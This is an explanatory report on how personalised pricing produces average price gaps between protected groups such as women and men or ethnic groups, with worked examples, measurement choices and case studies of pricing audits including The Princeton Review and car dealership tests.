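# Average price gaps between protected groups under personalised pricing: how they arise, how to measure them and when they are unfair

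## How prices set for each customer come to differ between groups

Personalised pricing means offering the same product to different customers at different prices based on data about them. Some sellers quote each shopper an individual price, but more commonly they advertise one price and send selected shoppers a discount. In both cases, prices can be higher on average for women than for men, or for one ethnic group than for another, even when the seller uses no data on gender or ethnicity. The average price gap is the mean offered price in one group minus the mean offered price in the other. The offered price is the price a customer sees, whether or not they buy, and the paid price is the price of a completed purchase.

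Charging everyone the same price is a fairly recent practice. In *The Price is Right*, an overview for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Spivack (2026) writes that it "purportedly" began with American Quakers in the mid-to-late 1800s. Haggling never disappeared, and shops have given discounts to students and older people for decades. Retailers can now hold more data on each customer, and use software to turn it into an offer almost at once.

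The seller mostly wants to use those data to estimate willingness to pay, the highest price at which a customer would still buy. A seller who knew it exactly could charge each customer that price, which economists call first-degree price discrimination. In third-degree price discrimination, the seller sets one price for a whole group, as with a student discount. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, classify pricing on customer features as third-degree but nearer to first-degree, since a seller with enough features can divide customers into very small groups.

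Personalised pricing differs from two familiar practices, dynamic pricing and the "pink tax". Dynamic pricing, which airlines and ride-hailing apps use, changes prices with the time of day and the level of demand, and needs no information about the individual buyer. The pink tax is a higher price on products marketed to women. Kallus and Zhou cite a study for the New York mayor's office that found that women paid 7% more on average, and that pink razors cost more than otherwise identical ones. But a pink razor costs the same whoever buys it, and a woman can buy the other razor instead. A customer offered a personalised price usually can't avoid it this way, and may not know that another price exists.

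Kallus and Zhou also separate prices based on willingness to pay from prices based on the cost or risk of serving a customer. Lenders pass on an expected loss when they charge more interest to borrowers who are more likely to default, and insurers do much the same. A shop usually bears the same cost for each customer who buys the same headphones, so if it charges two of them different prices, the reason is what each would pay. The distinction matters because people who accept a price difference that covers a cost may well reject one based only on how much a customer can be made to pay.

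A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or age, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is another variable that is correlated with a protected attribute, as postcode is with ethnicity in a segregated city. Direct discrimination means using the attribute itself, and indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group. The corresponding US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. A retailer can avoid direct discrimination by removing the attribute from its data, but avoiding indirect discrimination is much harder because the remaining variables may include proxies.

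### How common the practice is

Nobody outside the companies has a good count. The nearest thing to official evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition. In July 2024 it ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools and advice to hand over documents. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (FTC, 2025), published the following January, gives the FTC staff's first findings, drawn from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey.

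The staff found that these intermediaries worked with at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, department stores and online casinos. The tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing, past purchases, abandoned shopping carts and even how far down a page they scrolled. Some could use an estimate of a customer's price sensitivity to produce a personal price, discount or quote. Clients could add data, including a customer's gender or birthday, so protected attributes are available to some of these systems, whether or not they use them. Several suppliers told the agency that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed margin gains of 1–4%.

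In one of the staff's illustrations, a pharmacy might leave regular customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicines because it infers that they will buy anyway, and send discount codes to infrequent buyers who might otherwise stop buying. Loyal customers then pay more than occasional ones, although shelf prices have not changed.

The findings are more limited than the headlines suggested. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC press release that retailers "frequently use" personal information to set tailored prices, but the staff gave no figure for how often. The 250 clients include firms that sell only to other businesses, and some of the tools set one price for a whole group of stores. Some suppliers objected that they did not design their tools to set individual prices. Every example, including the pharmacy, is hypothetical, because the agency may publish such material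 only in aggregated or anonymous form. The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, complained of "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". The complaint was fair about the quality of the evidence. The staff wrote that their work on prices was still under way, and they did not measure price gaps between women and men or between ethnic groups.

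Antonie, Bruno and colleagues (2025), of the consultancy Cornerstone Research, judge in *Personalized Pricing* that granular personalised pricing is not yet widespread, because firms weigh the extra profit against the risk of angering customers and regulators. This is consistent with Spivack's report that the most common forms of personalisation are targeted discounts and loyalty programmes. A coupon that some people never receive is much less risky for a retailer than a price tag that changes from one shopper to the next, and it can have the same effect on the average price.

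Better information may become available. In August 2026 the FTC, which Ferguson now chairs, proposed a policy that would require sellers to disclose personalised pricing and the types of data behind it (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). On 28 October the FTC (2026) opened a new study, this time of companies that set prices themselves. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to describe the inputs, tools and procedures behind its prices, so the replies are due in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. There are no findings yet and no public timetable for them.

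### From purchase records to a price

*Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a pricing procedure that much of the research shares. The retailer first estimates, from a customer's features, how likely that customer is to buy at each possible price. It then picks the price with the highest expected profit.

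A seller has to estimate willingness to pay indirectly because, as Kallus and Zhou point out, it observes only whether someone bought at a given price. With many customers and several prices, it can work out what share of people with given features would buy at each price, which is their demand curve.

The simplest version assumes that willingness to pay among customers with the same features is uniformly distributed, so every value between 0 and some upper limit g is equally likely. At a price p, a share p/g of customers are willing to pay less than p and decline, and the remaining 1 − p/g buy. If g is 100 and the price is 60, then 40% buy. Conversely, a retailer that sees 40% of some type of customer buy at 60 can infer that g is 60/(1 − 0.4), or 100. Chen and colleagues write g as a function of the customer's features, and personalisation enters the model only through that function.

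Let c be the unit cost. A sale at price p earns p − c, and a sale happens with probability 1 − p/g, so the expected profit from one customer is

(p − c)(1 − p/g) = p + cp/g − p²/g − c.

Raising the price increases the profit on each sale and reduces the chance of making one. The best price is where the two effects balance, that is, where the slope of expected profit with respect to p is zero:

1 + c/g − 2p/g = 0, which gives p = (g + c)/2.

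The curve bends downwards everywhere (its second derivative is −2/g), so this is a maximum. The result holds when g is above c. Otherwise no customer of that type would pay more than the product costs, so the retailer gains nothing by selling to them.

The most profitable price lies halfway between the unit cost and the most that any customer of that type would pay. The price goes up by 5 if the retailer's estimate of g goes up by 10, or if the customer costs 10 more to serve. Willingness to pay and cost affect the price in the same way, which is one reason why you cannot tell from a price alone which of them produced it.

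Commercial systems are more elaborate. They fit demand curves of other shapes to hundreds of features, and Chen and colleagues train a neural network that also uses data on who is connected to whom on a social network. The price is still normally higher if a customer's features predict a higher willingness to pay.

### A gap of 8 without gender as an input

Suppose a product costs a retailer 20 per unit. According to its records, customers with a certain purchase history, such as often choosing more expensive brands, have g = 100, and all other customers have g = 60. The formula gives a price of (100 + 20)/2 = 60 for customers with that history and (60 + 20)/2 = 40 for everyone else.

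Both prices make sense for the retailer. A customer with the history buys at 60 with probability 0.4, which gives an expected profit of 40 × 0.4 = 16. A price of 50 or 70 would give 15. A customer without the history buys at 40 with probability one third, which gives an expected profit of about 6.7, but would never buy at 60.

Now suppose that the customers include equal numbers of women and men, and that 70% of the women and 30% of the men have the purchase history.

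| | With the history (price 60) | Without the history (price 40) | Average offered price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70% | 30% | 54 |
| Men | 30% | 70% | 46 |

The average price for women is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54, and for men it is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46, so the average price gap is 8. The procedure doesn't use gender, so it could run on a database with no gender field, and the person who built it may never have considered gender.

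The gap equals the difference between the shares of women and men who have the history, multiplied by the difference between the two prices. The shares differ by 40 percentage points and the prices by 20, so the gap is 0.4 × 20 = 8. If half of each group had the history, the gap would be zero, whatever the two prices were. If every woman had it and no man did, the gap would be 20, the most that this proxy could produce with these prices. A retailer could therefore widen the gap without changing its pricing rule, by attracting a different mix of customers.

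A unit cost that is the same for everyone raises both prices by the same amount, so the gap between them comes entirely from differences in willingness to pay. In the uniform case, the gap in average price equals the gap in mean willingness to pay. Mean willingness to pay is half of g, which is 44 for women and 36 for men, so both gaps are 8.

Women and men who have the purchase history are all offered 60, and those who lack it are all offered 40. Kallus and Zhou make the general point that equal prices for people with equal features do not guarantee equal average prices, because the features are distributed differently across the groups. A retailer accused of overcharging women could truthfully answer that it treats every woman as it treats a man with the same record, even though women face prices that are 8 higher on average. Both descriptions of the table are accurate, and much of the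 later argument over measurement is about which one should count.

In this example, once the retailer knows a customer's purchase history, learning their gender adds no information about willingness to pay, so the most profitable prices stay at 60 and 40. This is why removing gender from the data has so little effect on prices.

The example does not explain why the women have a higher willingness to pay. Kallus and Zhou observe that groups with a high willingness to pay usually have more money, so personalised prices may bring a product within reach of poorer customers who could not afford it at a single price. That is sometimes right, but people also pay more when they have few alternatives. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Staples, the office-supplies chain, varied its online prices by postcode, apparently according to the distance to a rival's store, and that customers in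 lower-income postcodes tended to see higher prices. An estimate of willingness to pay combines the effects of means, tastes and lack of alternatives, and the formula does not distinguish between them when setting prices.

### Direct use, prediction error and missed discounts

Proxies for willingness to pay get most of the attention, but a measured price gap can have other causes, and anyone who finds a gap has to consider all of them.

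The simplest way a gap can arise is for the retailer to use the attribute directly. Suppose the retailer in the example lost its purchase histories and knew only each customer's gender. For prices up to 60, the share of women who would buy is 0.7(1 − p/100) + 0.3(1 − p/60), which simplifies to 1 − 0.012p. This matches the demand of a single type of customer with g = 83.3, for whom the best price is 51.67. For men the same steps give g = 68.2 and a price of 44.09. (Prices above 60 would earn less from either group.) Openly charging by gender would therefore produce a gap of about 7.6, slightly smaller than the gap of 8 from the system that ignores gender. Most people would find the open version more offensive, and the law generally treats it more severely, even though the average woman would do a little better under it.

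Human sellers have always been able to base prices on what they see of a customer. Antonie and colleagues describe research on US car sales by Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso, published in 2003, which found that Black and Hispanic buyers paid about 2% more than white buyers for identical cars at a dealership. The researchers attributed most of the difference to factors such as income and education, and less of it to dealers judging people by their race. The gap was absent among people who bought online. However, online sellers at the time could observe very little about a shopper. They can now observe a good deal from browsing and purchase records, so the 2003 finding about online buyers may no longer hold.

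A gap can also come from errors in the retailer's estimate of demand. Kallus and Zhou ask whether the resulting errors in prices fall more heavily on one group. In the uniform model, an error in g changes the price by half as much. Errors that are balanced in both directions tend to cancel out in a group's average price, even though individuals are still charged the wrong price, but errors mostly in one direction shift the average. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men had the purchase history, so that correct prices would average 50 in both groups, and that the system wrongly credited the history to one in five of the women who lack it. Then 60% of women would be charged 60, their average price would rise to 52, and a gap of 2 would appear even though the groups did not differ in willingness to pay. This could happen if the retailer had little data on one group and filled in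 what was missing with patterns learned from the other.

Unlike the gap of 8, such a gap costs the retailer money. The wrongly classified women are willing to pay at most 60, so practically none of them buy at a price of 60. The firm therefore has its own reasons to fix the error once someone points it out. The gap of 8 comes from accurate estimates, so removing it would normally reduce the firm's profit.

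Discounts can also open a gap when they reach groups unequally. Chen and colleagues note that personalised prices often take the form of a discount from a publicly announced baseline. The running example can be rewritten that way, with the same prices and the same gap: the list price is 60, and customers without the purchase history receive a coupon for 20. Now suppose the retailer issues the coupon only through its app, which all the eligible men have but only half of the eligible women. The share of women who get the discount falls from 30% to 15%, their average offered price rises from 54 to 57, and the gap grows by 3 to 11. The increase comes from unequal access to the app, not from differences in willingness to pay. Loyalty schemes, codes for first-time visitors and coupons posted to selected neighbourhoods can have the same effect. An audit of the pricing algorithm alone could miss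 it, because the algorithm set the same discount for every eligible customer.

### The Princeton Review's postcode prices

Location is one of the oldest grounds for charging different prices, and prices based on it can differ on average between groups that tend to live in different areas. The best-documented case is The Princeton Review, a US company that prepares school pupils for the SAT, a university entrance test. Its website asked customers for their ZIP code (US postcode) before showing the price of an online tutoring package.

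A group of Harvard students first noticed the differences. In *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues (2015) entered 32,989 ZIP codes and found the same package priced at $2,760 in 74% of them, $3,000 in 18% and $3,240 in about 8%. They argued that an online service should cost the same everywhere because it uses the same tutors wherever the pupil lives.

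Journalists at ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, then collected prices in the summer of 2015 and compared them with census data. They focused on the most expensive package, which cost $6,600 to $8,400 depending on the ZIP code. Asians made up 4.9% of the US population but more than 8% of people in the areas with higher prices. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, which describes the method, Larson, Mattu and Angwin (2015) calculate that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to be quoted one of the higher prices.

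Income cannot fully explain why Asian Americans were more likely to get a higher price. It might explain some of the difference, because people in high-income areas were about twice as likely to get a higher price as people elsewhere, and Asian Americans might live in richer places. Larson and colleagues tested this by splitting the areas at the national median income. In the richer half, Asian Americans were 1.4 times as likely as other people to get a higher price, which was below the national ratio. In the poorer half they were 2.2 times as likely, which was above it. The results stayed much the same when the researchers removed New York City, where every area had the top price.

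That check matters for ProPublica's most striking example, which comes from New York. In one ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, 70.5% of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884, below the national median, yet the site quoted the maximum price of $8,400. It quoted the same price throughout the New York area, including Manhattan. A coarse regional rule therefore gave a lower-income, mostly Asian neighbourhood the same price as richer areas nearby. This is not evidence that the company singled the neighbourhood out. Affluent districts of Dallas got the lowest price, which suggests that the rule did not follow wealth very closely either.

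The Princeton Review called the differences in impact incidental. It said that its prices reflected the costs of running the business and the competition in each market, and that tutors usually lived in the same area as their pupils. It added that areas with higher prices would also contain disproportionate numbers of journalists, Democratic voters and people who work in finance. If the company was right about its tutors, costs explain part of the price difference. Costs explain little if the tutors were interchangeable, as the students argued, and the rest of the difference then reflects what customers in each area would pay. Deciding between the two accounts would require the company's costs in each region, because prices and census data are not enough.

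By the stricter definitions this was hardly personalised pricing, because everyone in a region saw the same price and some regions covered several states. Even so, a single crude proxy was enough to produce the disparity, and systems of the kind that the FTC staff described can combine dozens. The ratio of 1.8 describes the chance of seeing a higher price, so it does not give an average gap in dollars. It is also based on where Asian Americans live, whether or not they wanted tutoring. Neither the students nor ProPublica measured the average gap between the prices offered to, or paid by, Asian families and others who used the site.

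## Choosing which prices to compare and how to express the gap

To measure an average price gap, an auditor has to decide whose prices go into each average, whether to use prices offered or prices paid, and which products to treat as the same. Each choice affects the measured gap, and some can reverse its sign.

### The average gap and related measures

Chen and colleagues state the basic rule. Suppose a retailer has n₁ women and n₀ men among its customers and offers customer i the price pᵢ. Its prices satisfy the rule if

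| (sum of pᵢ over women)/n₁ − (sum of pᵢ over men)/n₀ | ≤ τ.

The two fractions are the average offered prices, and τ (tau) is the tolerance, which a regulator might set. In the running example the left-hand side is |54 − 46| = 8, so the retailer passes with a tolerance of 10 and fails with a tolerance of 5. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a gap of 8 against men would give the same result, and an auditor should report the signed difference as well.

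The formula counts each customer once, but web logs usually count page views. If customers with the purchase history view the product twice as often as the others, the average price per view is 56.47 for women and 49.23 for men. The gap is then 7.24, although no price has changed.

Kallus and Zhou define four conditions that an auditor might check. In the table, P is the offered price, E[P] is its mean and x stands for a customer's features, such as purchase history.

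| Measure | Condition | Question | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of means | E[P] is the same for women and men | Do women and men face the same price on average? | No: 54 and 46 |
| Price parity | P is statistically independent of gender | Is every price equally common among women and men? | No: 70% of women and 30% of men face the price of 60 |
| Equal prices for equal features | p(x, woman) = p(x, man) for every x | Do a woman and a man with the same record face the same price? | Yes |
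| Parity given purchase | P is independent of gender among buyers, and also among non-buyers | Did women and men who made the same decision face the same prices? | No: buyers paid 54.74 and 46.79 on average |

Price parity guarantees equal mean prices across groups, but the reverse does not hold. Charging equal prices for equal features guarantees neither price parity nor equal means. Kallus and Zhou consider equality of means more relevant to consumer goods. For lending and insurance, where some customers cost more to serve, they prefer to compare only customers who are alike in relevant ways.

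### Offered prices and paid prices

Paid prices are often easier to get than offered prices, because every shop keeps sales records but few record each price they show. The choice makes little difference in the running example, because customers buy at similar rates at the two prices (40% at 60 and 33.3% at 40). Of every 100 women, 70 are offered the price of 60 and 28 of them buy, while 30 are offered the price of 40 and 10 of them buy. The 38 buyers pay 2,080 in total, an average of 54.74. The same calculation for men gives 46.79. The gap is 7.94 in paid prices and 8 in offered prices.

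The gaps in paid and offered prices can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a fault in the system raises the price to 95 for women with the purchase history. Only 5% of them still buy, so of every 100 women, 3.5 on average pay 95 and 10 pay 40. The average price women pay falls slightly to 54.26, and the gap in paid prices narrows from 7.94 to 7.47. But the average price offered to women rises from 54 to 78.5, and the gap in offered prices widens from 8 to 32.5. Most of the women who saw the new price bought nothing, so their offers don't appear in sales records. An auditor who has only paid prices should at least report purchase rates next to them. Here the rate among women falls from 38% to 13.5%.

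Offered prices are the better default for judging how a seller treats its customers, because a high price can also harm people who don't buy. Someone who would have bought at 40 but walks away at 60 has lost something. Kallus and Zhou give a reason for looking only at buyers, which is that a price affects a customer's welfare only if the customer buys. That is true of money spent, so paid prices are the right ones for working out how much more women spent on the product.

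The choice between offered and paid prices also matters to a regulator. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, model a monopolist that must offer the same distribution of prices to two groups of customers who cost the same to serve. A stricter version of the rule also requires purchase rates and paid prices to match. When the seller maximises profit under the stricter rule, the group with the higher willingness to pay gains and the other group loses, so a rule about paid prices may hurt the people it was meant to help.

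### When the averages match and the prices do not

Suppose a retailer offers every man a price of 50, half of the women 30 and the other half 70. Both groups have an average price of 50, so the average gap is zero, but no woman is offered the same price as any man. If the women offered 70 are mostly older, or mostly live in one district, an auditor would want to know that, and the average gap doesn't show it.

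In *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023) show how easy it is to equalise averages alone. In their motor insurance data, the average predicted chance of a claim was 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. Raising every woman's figure by 5.8% and lowering every man's by 3% makes the means equal. They call this "a bit too simplistic" because it ignores the other differences between the two distributions.

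To detect such differences, an auditor needs a distance between distributions. The most useful for prices is the Wasserstein distance. Line up the women from the lowest price to the highest, do the same with the men, and compare the people at the same relative position. The distance is the average size of the difference:

W = ∫₀¹ |Q₁(u) − Q₀(u)| du,

where Q₁(u) is the price at position u in the women's line, so that Q₁(0.5) is their median price, and Q₀(u) is the same for men. In the example with prices of 30, 50 and 70, every comparison gives a difference of 20, so W is 20. In the running example, the prices differ only between positions 0.3 and 0.7, where women face 60 and men 40. The distance is 0.4 × 20 = 8, the same as the average gap. The two figures agree whenever one group's price is at least as high as the other's at every position. Otherwise the distance is larger than the gap.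 (Charpentier and colleagues mostly use a version that squares the differences, which gives more weight to large ones.)

An alternative is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, across all possible sets of prices, between the shares of the two groups that face a price in the set. It equals 1 in the example with 30, 50 and 70, because the groups have no price in common. It would still equal 1 if the women faced 49 and 51, although the Wasserstein distance would then be only 1 unit of money. Someone who cares how much people are charged will usually want the Wasserstein distance. Like the rule with the vertical bars, the Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it can supplement the average gap but not replace it. It is also above zero in almost any sample, even if the retailer treats both groups identically, because two random samples rarely match exactly.

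### Keeping the product the same

Most shops sell several products, and averaging prices across them can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a shop charges men 10 and women 11 for a cheap product, and men 100 and women 110 for an expensive one, so women face a price 10% higher on both. But 80% of women's page views are of the cheap product, and 80% of men's are of the expensive one. The average price across views is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 110 = 30.8 for women and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82 for men. Judged by these averages, women seem to get a much better deal.

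The cure is to compare prices product by product, then combine the results using the same weights for both groups.

| Share of the cheap product in both averages | Women | Men | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in women's views | 30.8 | 28 | 2.8 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 60.5 | 55 | 5.5 | 1.10 |
| 20%, as in men's views | 90.2 | 82 | 8.2 | 1.10 |

All of these weights correctly show that women pay more, but the size of the gap in money depends heavily on which weights are used. The ratio is 1.10 under all of them only because women pay 10% more for each product. If they paid 10% more for the cheap product alone, the ratio would be about 1.03 with women's weights and 1.002 with men's. An auditor therefore has to state the weights, and preferably choose them before seeing the results.

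When a retailer decides what each customer sees, comparing prices with the product mix held fixed can miss differences in treatment. For example, it would not detect that a site shows women the expensive headphones first and men the cheap ones. The products that each group sees therefore need a separate comparison.

### What the "pink tax" studies compare

Research on the pink tax has run into the same difficulty, because the researcher has to decide which women's and men's products are similar enough to compare. The 7% figure that Kallus and Zhou quote comes from *From Cradle to Cane* (Bessendorf, 2015), a study by New York City's Department of Consumer Affairs. Bessendorf collected full prices, ignoring sales, for 794 items of 35 types, from scooters to walking canes, at 24 retailers, and matched each women's or girls' item by hand with a similar one for men or boys. The average prices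 of the 35 types add up to $911.80 for the women's versions and $851.42 for the men's, a difference of 7%. The women's version cost more in 42% of the 397 pairs, the men's cost more in 18%, and the prices were equal in the other 40%.

A few pairs can have a large effect on a total like this. The difference was biggest in personal care, at 13%, but it falls to about 8% without shampoo and conditioner. Moshary, Tuchman and Bhatia (2021), in *Investigating the Pink Tax*, re-examined the personal care pairs and found that two of the eight shampoo comparisons compared one men's 2-in-1 product with a women's shampoo and a women's conditioner together. Only a third of the 30 pairs whose ingredients they could check had the same leading ingredients.

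The same researchers made their own comparison using scanner data from nearly 40,000 US stores for 2015–2018. They used brand names, labels, a drugstore's website and the purchases of all-female and all-male households to identify products aimed at women or men, then compared average prices within stores. Pack size alone could reverse a result. For example, women's razor blades were 19% cheaper per pack but 19% more expensive per blade.

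In a summary of the work for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Moshary and colleagues (2022) report that women's products cost 11% more per unit than men's from the same manufacturer, averaged across categories. When they compared only products with the same maker and the same leading ingredients, the women's versions were 0.05% cheaper. The 2021 draft had put that figure at 5%, so the estimate moved a good deal between versions, but neither found a premium for women. The later version of the paper, *Gender-Based Pricing in Consumer Packaged Goods* by Moshary, Tuchman and Vajravelu (2021), describes the remaining differences as small, with the women's product cheaper in three of five categories. (Bhatia and Vajravelu are the same person.)

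The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Bessendorf argued that shoppers can only choose from the products on sale, so a woman who wants a women's product pays the higher price whatever the reason for it. Moshary and colleagues asked whether manufacturers charge women more for the same contents. Their evidence on that question is much stronger, because it covers far more products and does not rely on one person's judgement of which products look similar. Their matched comparison leaves out razors, because razors have no list of ingredients.

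Shelf prices like these are not evidence of personalised pricing. *The Pink Tax* (Barnes and Brounstein, 2026) comes closer because it uses data on what individuals paid, covering purchases by 49,256 single-person US households between 2004 and 2019. Women paid about 5% more per unit than men within the same product category, such as disposable razors. For the identical item, bought in the same chain, county and month, women paid 1.4% less than men of similar age, income and education. The sign changes because women chose more expensive products and used deals and coupons more. The 1.4% is a gap in prices paid, so it could arise even if every shopper had received the same offers.

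### Ratios and discounts

An auditor who has chosen which prices to compare can still express the gap in several ways. In the running example, women's average price is 8 higher than men's, a gap equal to 17% of men's average or 15% of women's. The unit cost is 20, so the retailer's average margin is 34 on offers to women and 26 on offers to men, a difference of 31% relative to men. For one product, the gap in money is the clearest figure. A ratio is more useful for comparing products with very different prices, provided that the auditor says which group is the base.

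Comparing average discounts can also mislead, because their ratio depends on the list price. Suppose the list price is 60 and customers without the history get a coupon for 20. Women get an average discount of 6 and men get 14, more than twice as much. If the retailer raises the list price to 80 and gives everyone an extra 20 off, all customers face the same prices as before and the gap is still 8. But the average discounts are now 26 and 34, so men's is only 31% larger. By raising the list price and every discount by the same amount, a retailer could bring the ratio as close to 1 as it liked. It is safer to compare prices after discounts.

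Kallus and Zhou suggest another way to judge discounts, by looking only at "responders", the customers who buy with the discount and would not have bought without it. In the running example, customers without the history never buy at 60, so all responders pay 40 and there is no gap among them. The idea is to allow price differences needed to win a sale. Anyone who objects to pricing on willingness to pay will reject this, as Kallus and Zhou acknowledge. The method is also hard to apply, because a sales record does not show what a customer would have done at the other price.

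Limits on prices can also take different forms. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (2022) proposes caps on the difference or the ratio between the highest and lowest price that any two customers face. In the running example, the difference is 20 and the ratio is 1.5. Such a cap needs no data on gender and limits every group gap, because two groups' average prices cannot be further apart than the highest and lowest prices. Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, instead express the limit as a share of the gap that would exist without the rule. A required cut of a quarter would reduce the gap of 8 to 6. The drawback is that a retailer whose gap would otherwise be 20 could keep a gap of 15.

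### More than two groups

Two groups have one gap between them, but five ethnic groups have ten because each pair has its own. Reporting only the largest gap is simple, but that gap will often involve the smallest group, whose average is the least reliable. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) builds its measure from comparisons between every pair of groups, which uses all the data but does not show which group is worse off. Elmachtoub and colleagues also consider a limit on the highest price that any group faces. This limit addresses concern for the worst-off group, but a retailer could meet it and still have large gaps below it. The simplest option is a table of each group's average price and size, from which a reader can work out any of these figures.

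Some gaps appear only when attributes are combined. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car insurance, found that both gender and birthplace influenced the prices drivers were quoted. Suppose a seller charges 60 to foreign-born women and native-born men, and 40 to native-born women and foreign-born men, with equal numbers in all four groups. The average price is then 50 for women, for men, for foreign-born customers and for native-born customers. An audit of either attribute alone would find no gap in average prices, even though foreign-born women pay 20 more than foreign-born men.

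Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations and 780 pairs, and a sample of 1,000 customers would average 25 people per combination. An auditor will usually have to pick a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or on what the seller's data could reveal.

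## Collecting the prices that different customers are shown

A website normally shows each visitor one price, so an auditor who wants to compare women's prices with men's has to collect the prices shown to many visitors. The five main options are to send trained people to shop, create artificial customer profiles, ask volunteers to look up prices on their own accounts, obtain the seller's records, or use transaction data that someone else has published. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms, most of them on search engines, advertising and recommendations. It named price discrimination as a subject for future audits, especially where race, age and gender combine.

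### Why a paired test can miss the average gap

Suppose an auditor opens two accounts with the retailer in the running example, identical except that one belongs to a woman and the other to a man. Neither account has a purchase history, so the retailer offers both a price of 40. If the auditor then buys the same expensive brands on both accounts, the retailer offers both a price of 60. A thousand such pairs would give the same result. The auditor could correctly conclude that the retailer does not use gender, yet women would still face prices 8 higher on average.

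A paired test changes one field and holds everything else constant, so it shows whether the seller uses that field. The gap of 8 exists because more women than men have the purchase history, and a paired test removes that difference by giving both profiles the same history. To measure the gap, an auditor needs either real customers or profiles that reproduce their histories in the right proportions. For example, the auditor would find the gap with 100 female profiles, 70 of them with the history, and 100 male profiles, 30 of them with it. But the auditor would have to get those proportions from another source and know which parts of a history the seller uses.

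The two measurements can have opposite signs. The last row of the table covers the case where the retailer uses purchase histories and also takes 3 off the price for every woman.

| What the retailer uses | Difference in a paired test of gender | Average price gap |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase history only | 0 | 8 |
| Gender only | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Purchase history, with 3 off for women | −3 | 5 |

A paired test therefore provides evidence about direct discrimination, while the average gap is the starting point for a claim of indirect discrimination. An auditor who reports only one of these measures should say which one it is.

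### Trained testers at car dealerships

Paired tests of prices are older than online shopping. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to 153 randomly chosen dealerships in the Chicago area. Two testers visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model. Each pair consisted of a white man and either a white woman, a black woman or a black man.

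The researchers tried to make the testers as alike as possible. All were aged 28 to 32, had three or four years of education after school, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. They told the dealer they had their own financing, so the dealer had no reason to worry about default. They then waited for an offer, countered with an estimate of what the car had cost the dealer, and raised their bids by a fixed formula until the dealer accepted or refused to bargain further. None of them knew the study was about discrimination or that a second tester would visit.

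Ayres and Siegelman compared the dealer's profit on each offer (the price minus the estimated cost) because the cars differed. For white men, the average profit was $1,019 on first offers and $564 on final offers. The table shows how much more dealers asked other groups to pay.

| Tester | Testers | Tests | First offer | Final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 7 | 53 | +$109 | +$92 |
| Black women | 8 | 60 | +$318 | +$411 |
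| Black men | 5 | 40 | +$935 | +$1,101 |

The differences were statistically significant for black testers but not for white women. In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received was lower than the final offer his counterpart got after bargaining.

Some of the dealers' behaviour suggests that they were estimating willingness to pay. They opened at the full sticker price with 9% of white men and 29% of the other testers, perhaps because they assumed that white men knew the price was negotiable. They were also more than 2.5 times as likely to ask the other testers how they had got to the dealership, and a buyer without a car has more trouble visiting competitors.

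Human testers allow an auditor to study sellers who bargain face to face, but nobody can assign race or gender to a person at random. *Race effects on eBay* (2015) points out that some behaviour or demeanour correlated with race might have caused the difference in Ayres and Siegelman's study. The study had only five black male testers, so one or two unusual bargainers could have affected the result. Ayres and Siegelman looked for differences between individual testers and found little, but they acknowledged that they could not test for differences correlated with race or gender. Because the testers followed a script, I would be surprised if demeanour explained the whole $1,100 difference, but it could explain some of it.

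They also warned that their results might not hold for ordinary car buyers, who follow no script. The results measure how dealers respond to a fixed bargaining strategy, not the average price gap among people who buy cars.

### Artificial profiles that differ in one field

A computer program can fill in an online form thousands of times without the changes in manner that a human tester might show. *Testing software for non-discrimination*, the audit of Italian car insurance, used this method on a popular price-comparison website in January 2024. Its 7,680 queries covered every combination of ten fields, including gender, birthplace, age, city, education and type of car. For each query there was another that differed only in gender, and others that differed only in birthplace. The researchers also submitted pairs of identical queries to see how much quotes varied when every field was the same.

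The table compares the cheapest quote that each profile received.

| Difference between the two profiles | Pairs within €5 | Median difference | Mean difference | Middle 90% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical queries) | 98% | €0 | €7 | €0 to €0 |
| Woman instead of man | 89% | €0 | €4 | −€14 to €6 |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | 10% | €29 | €92 | −€8 to €538 |
| Born in China instead of Milan | 10% | €103 | €118 | −€104 to €395 |
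| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | 0% | €125 | €148 | −€255 to €539 |

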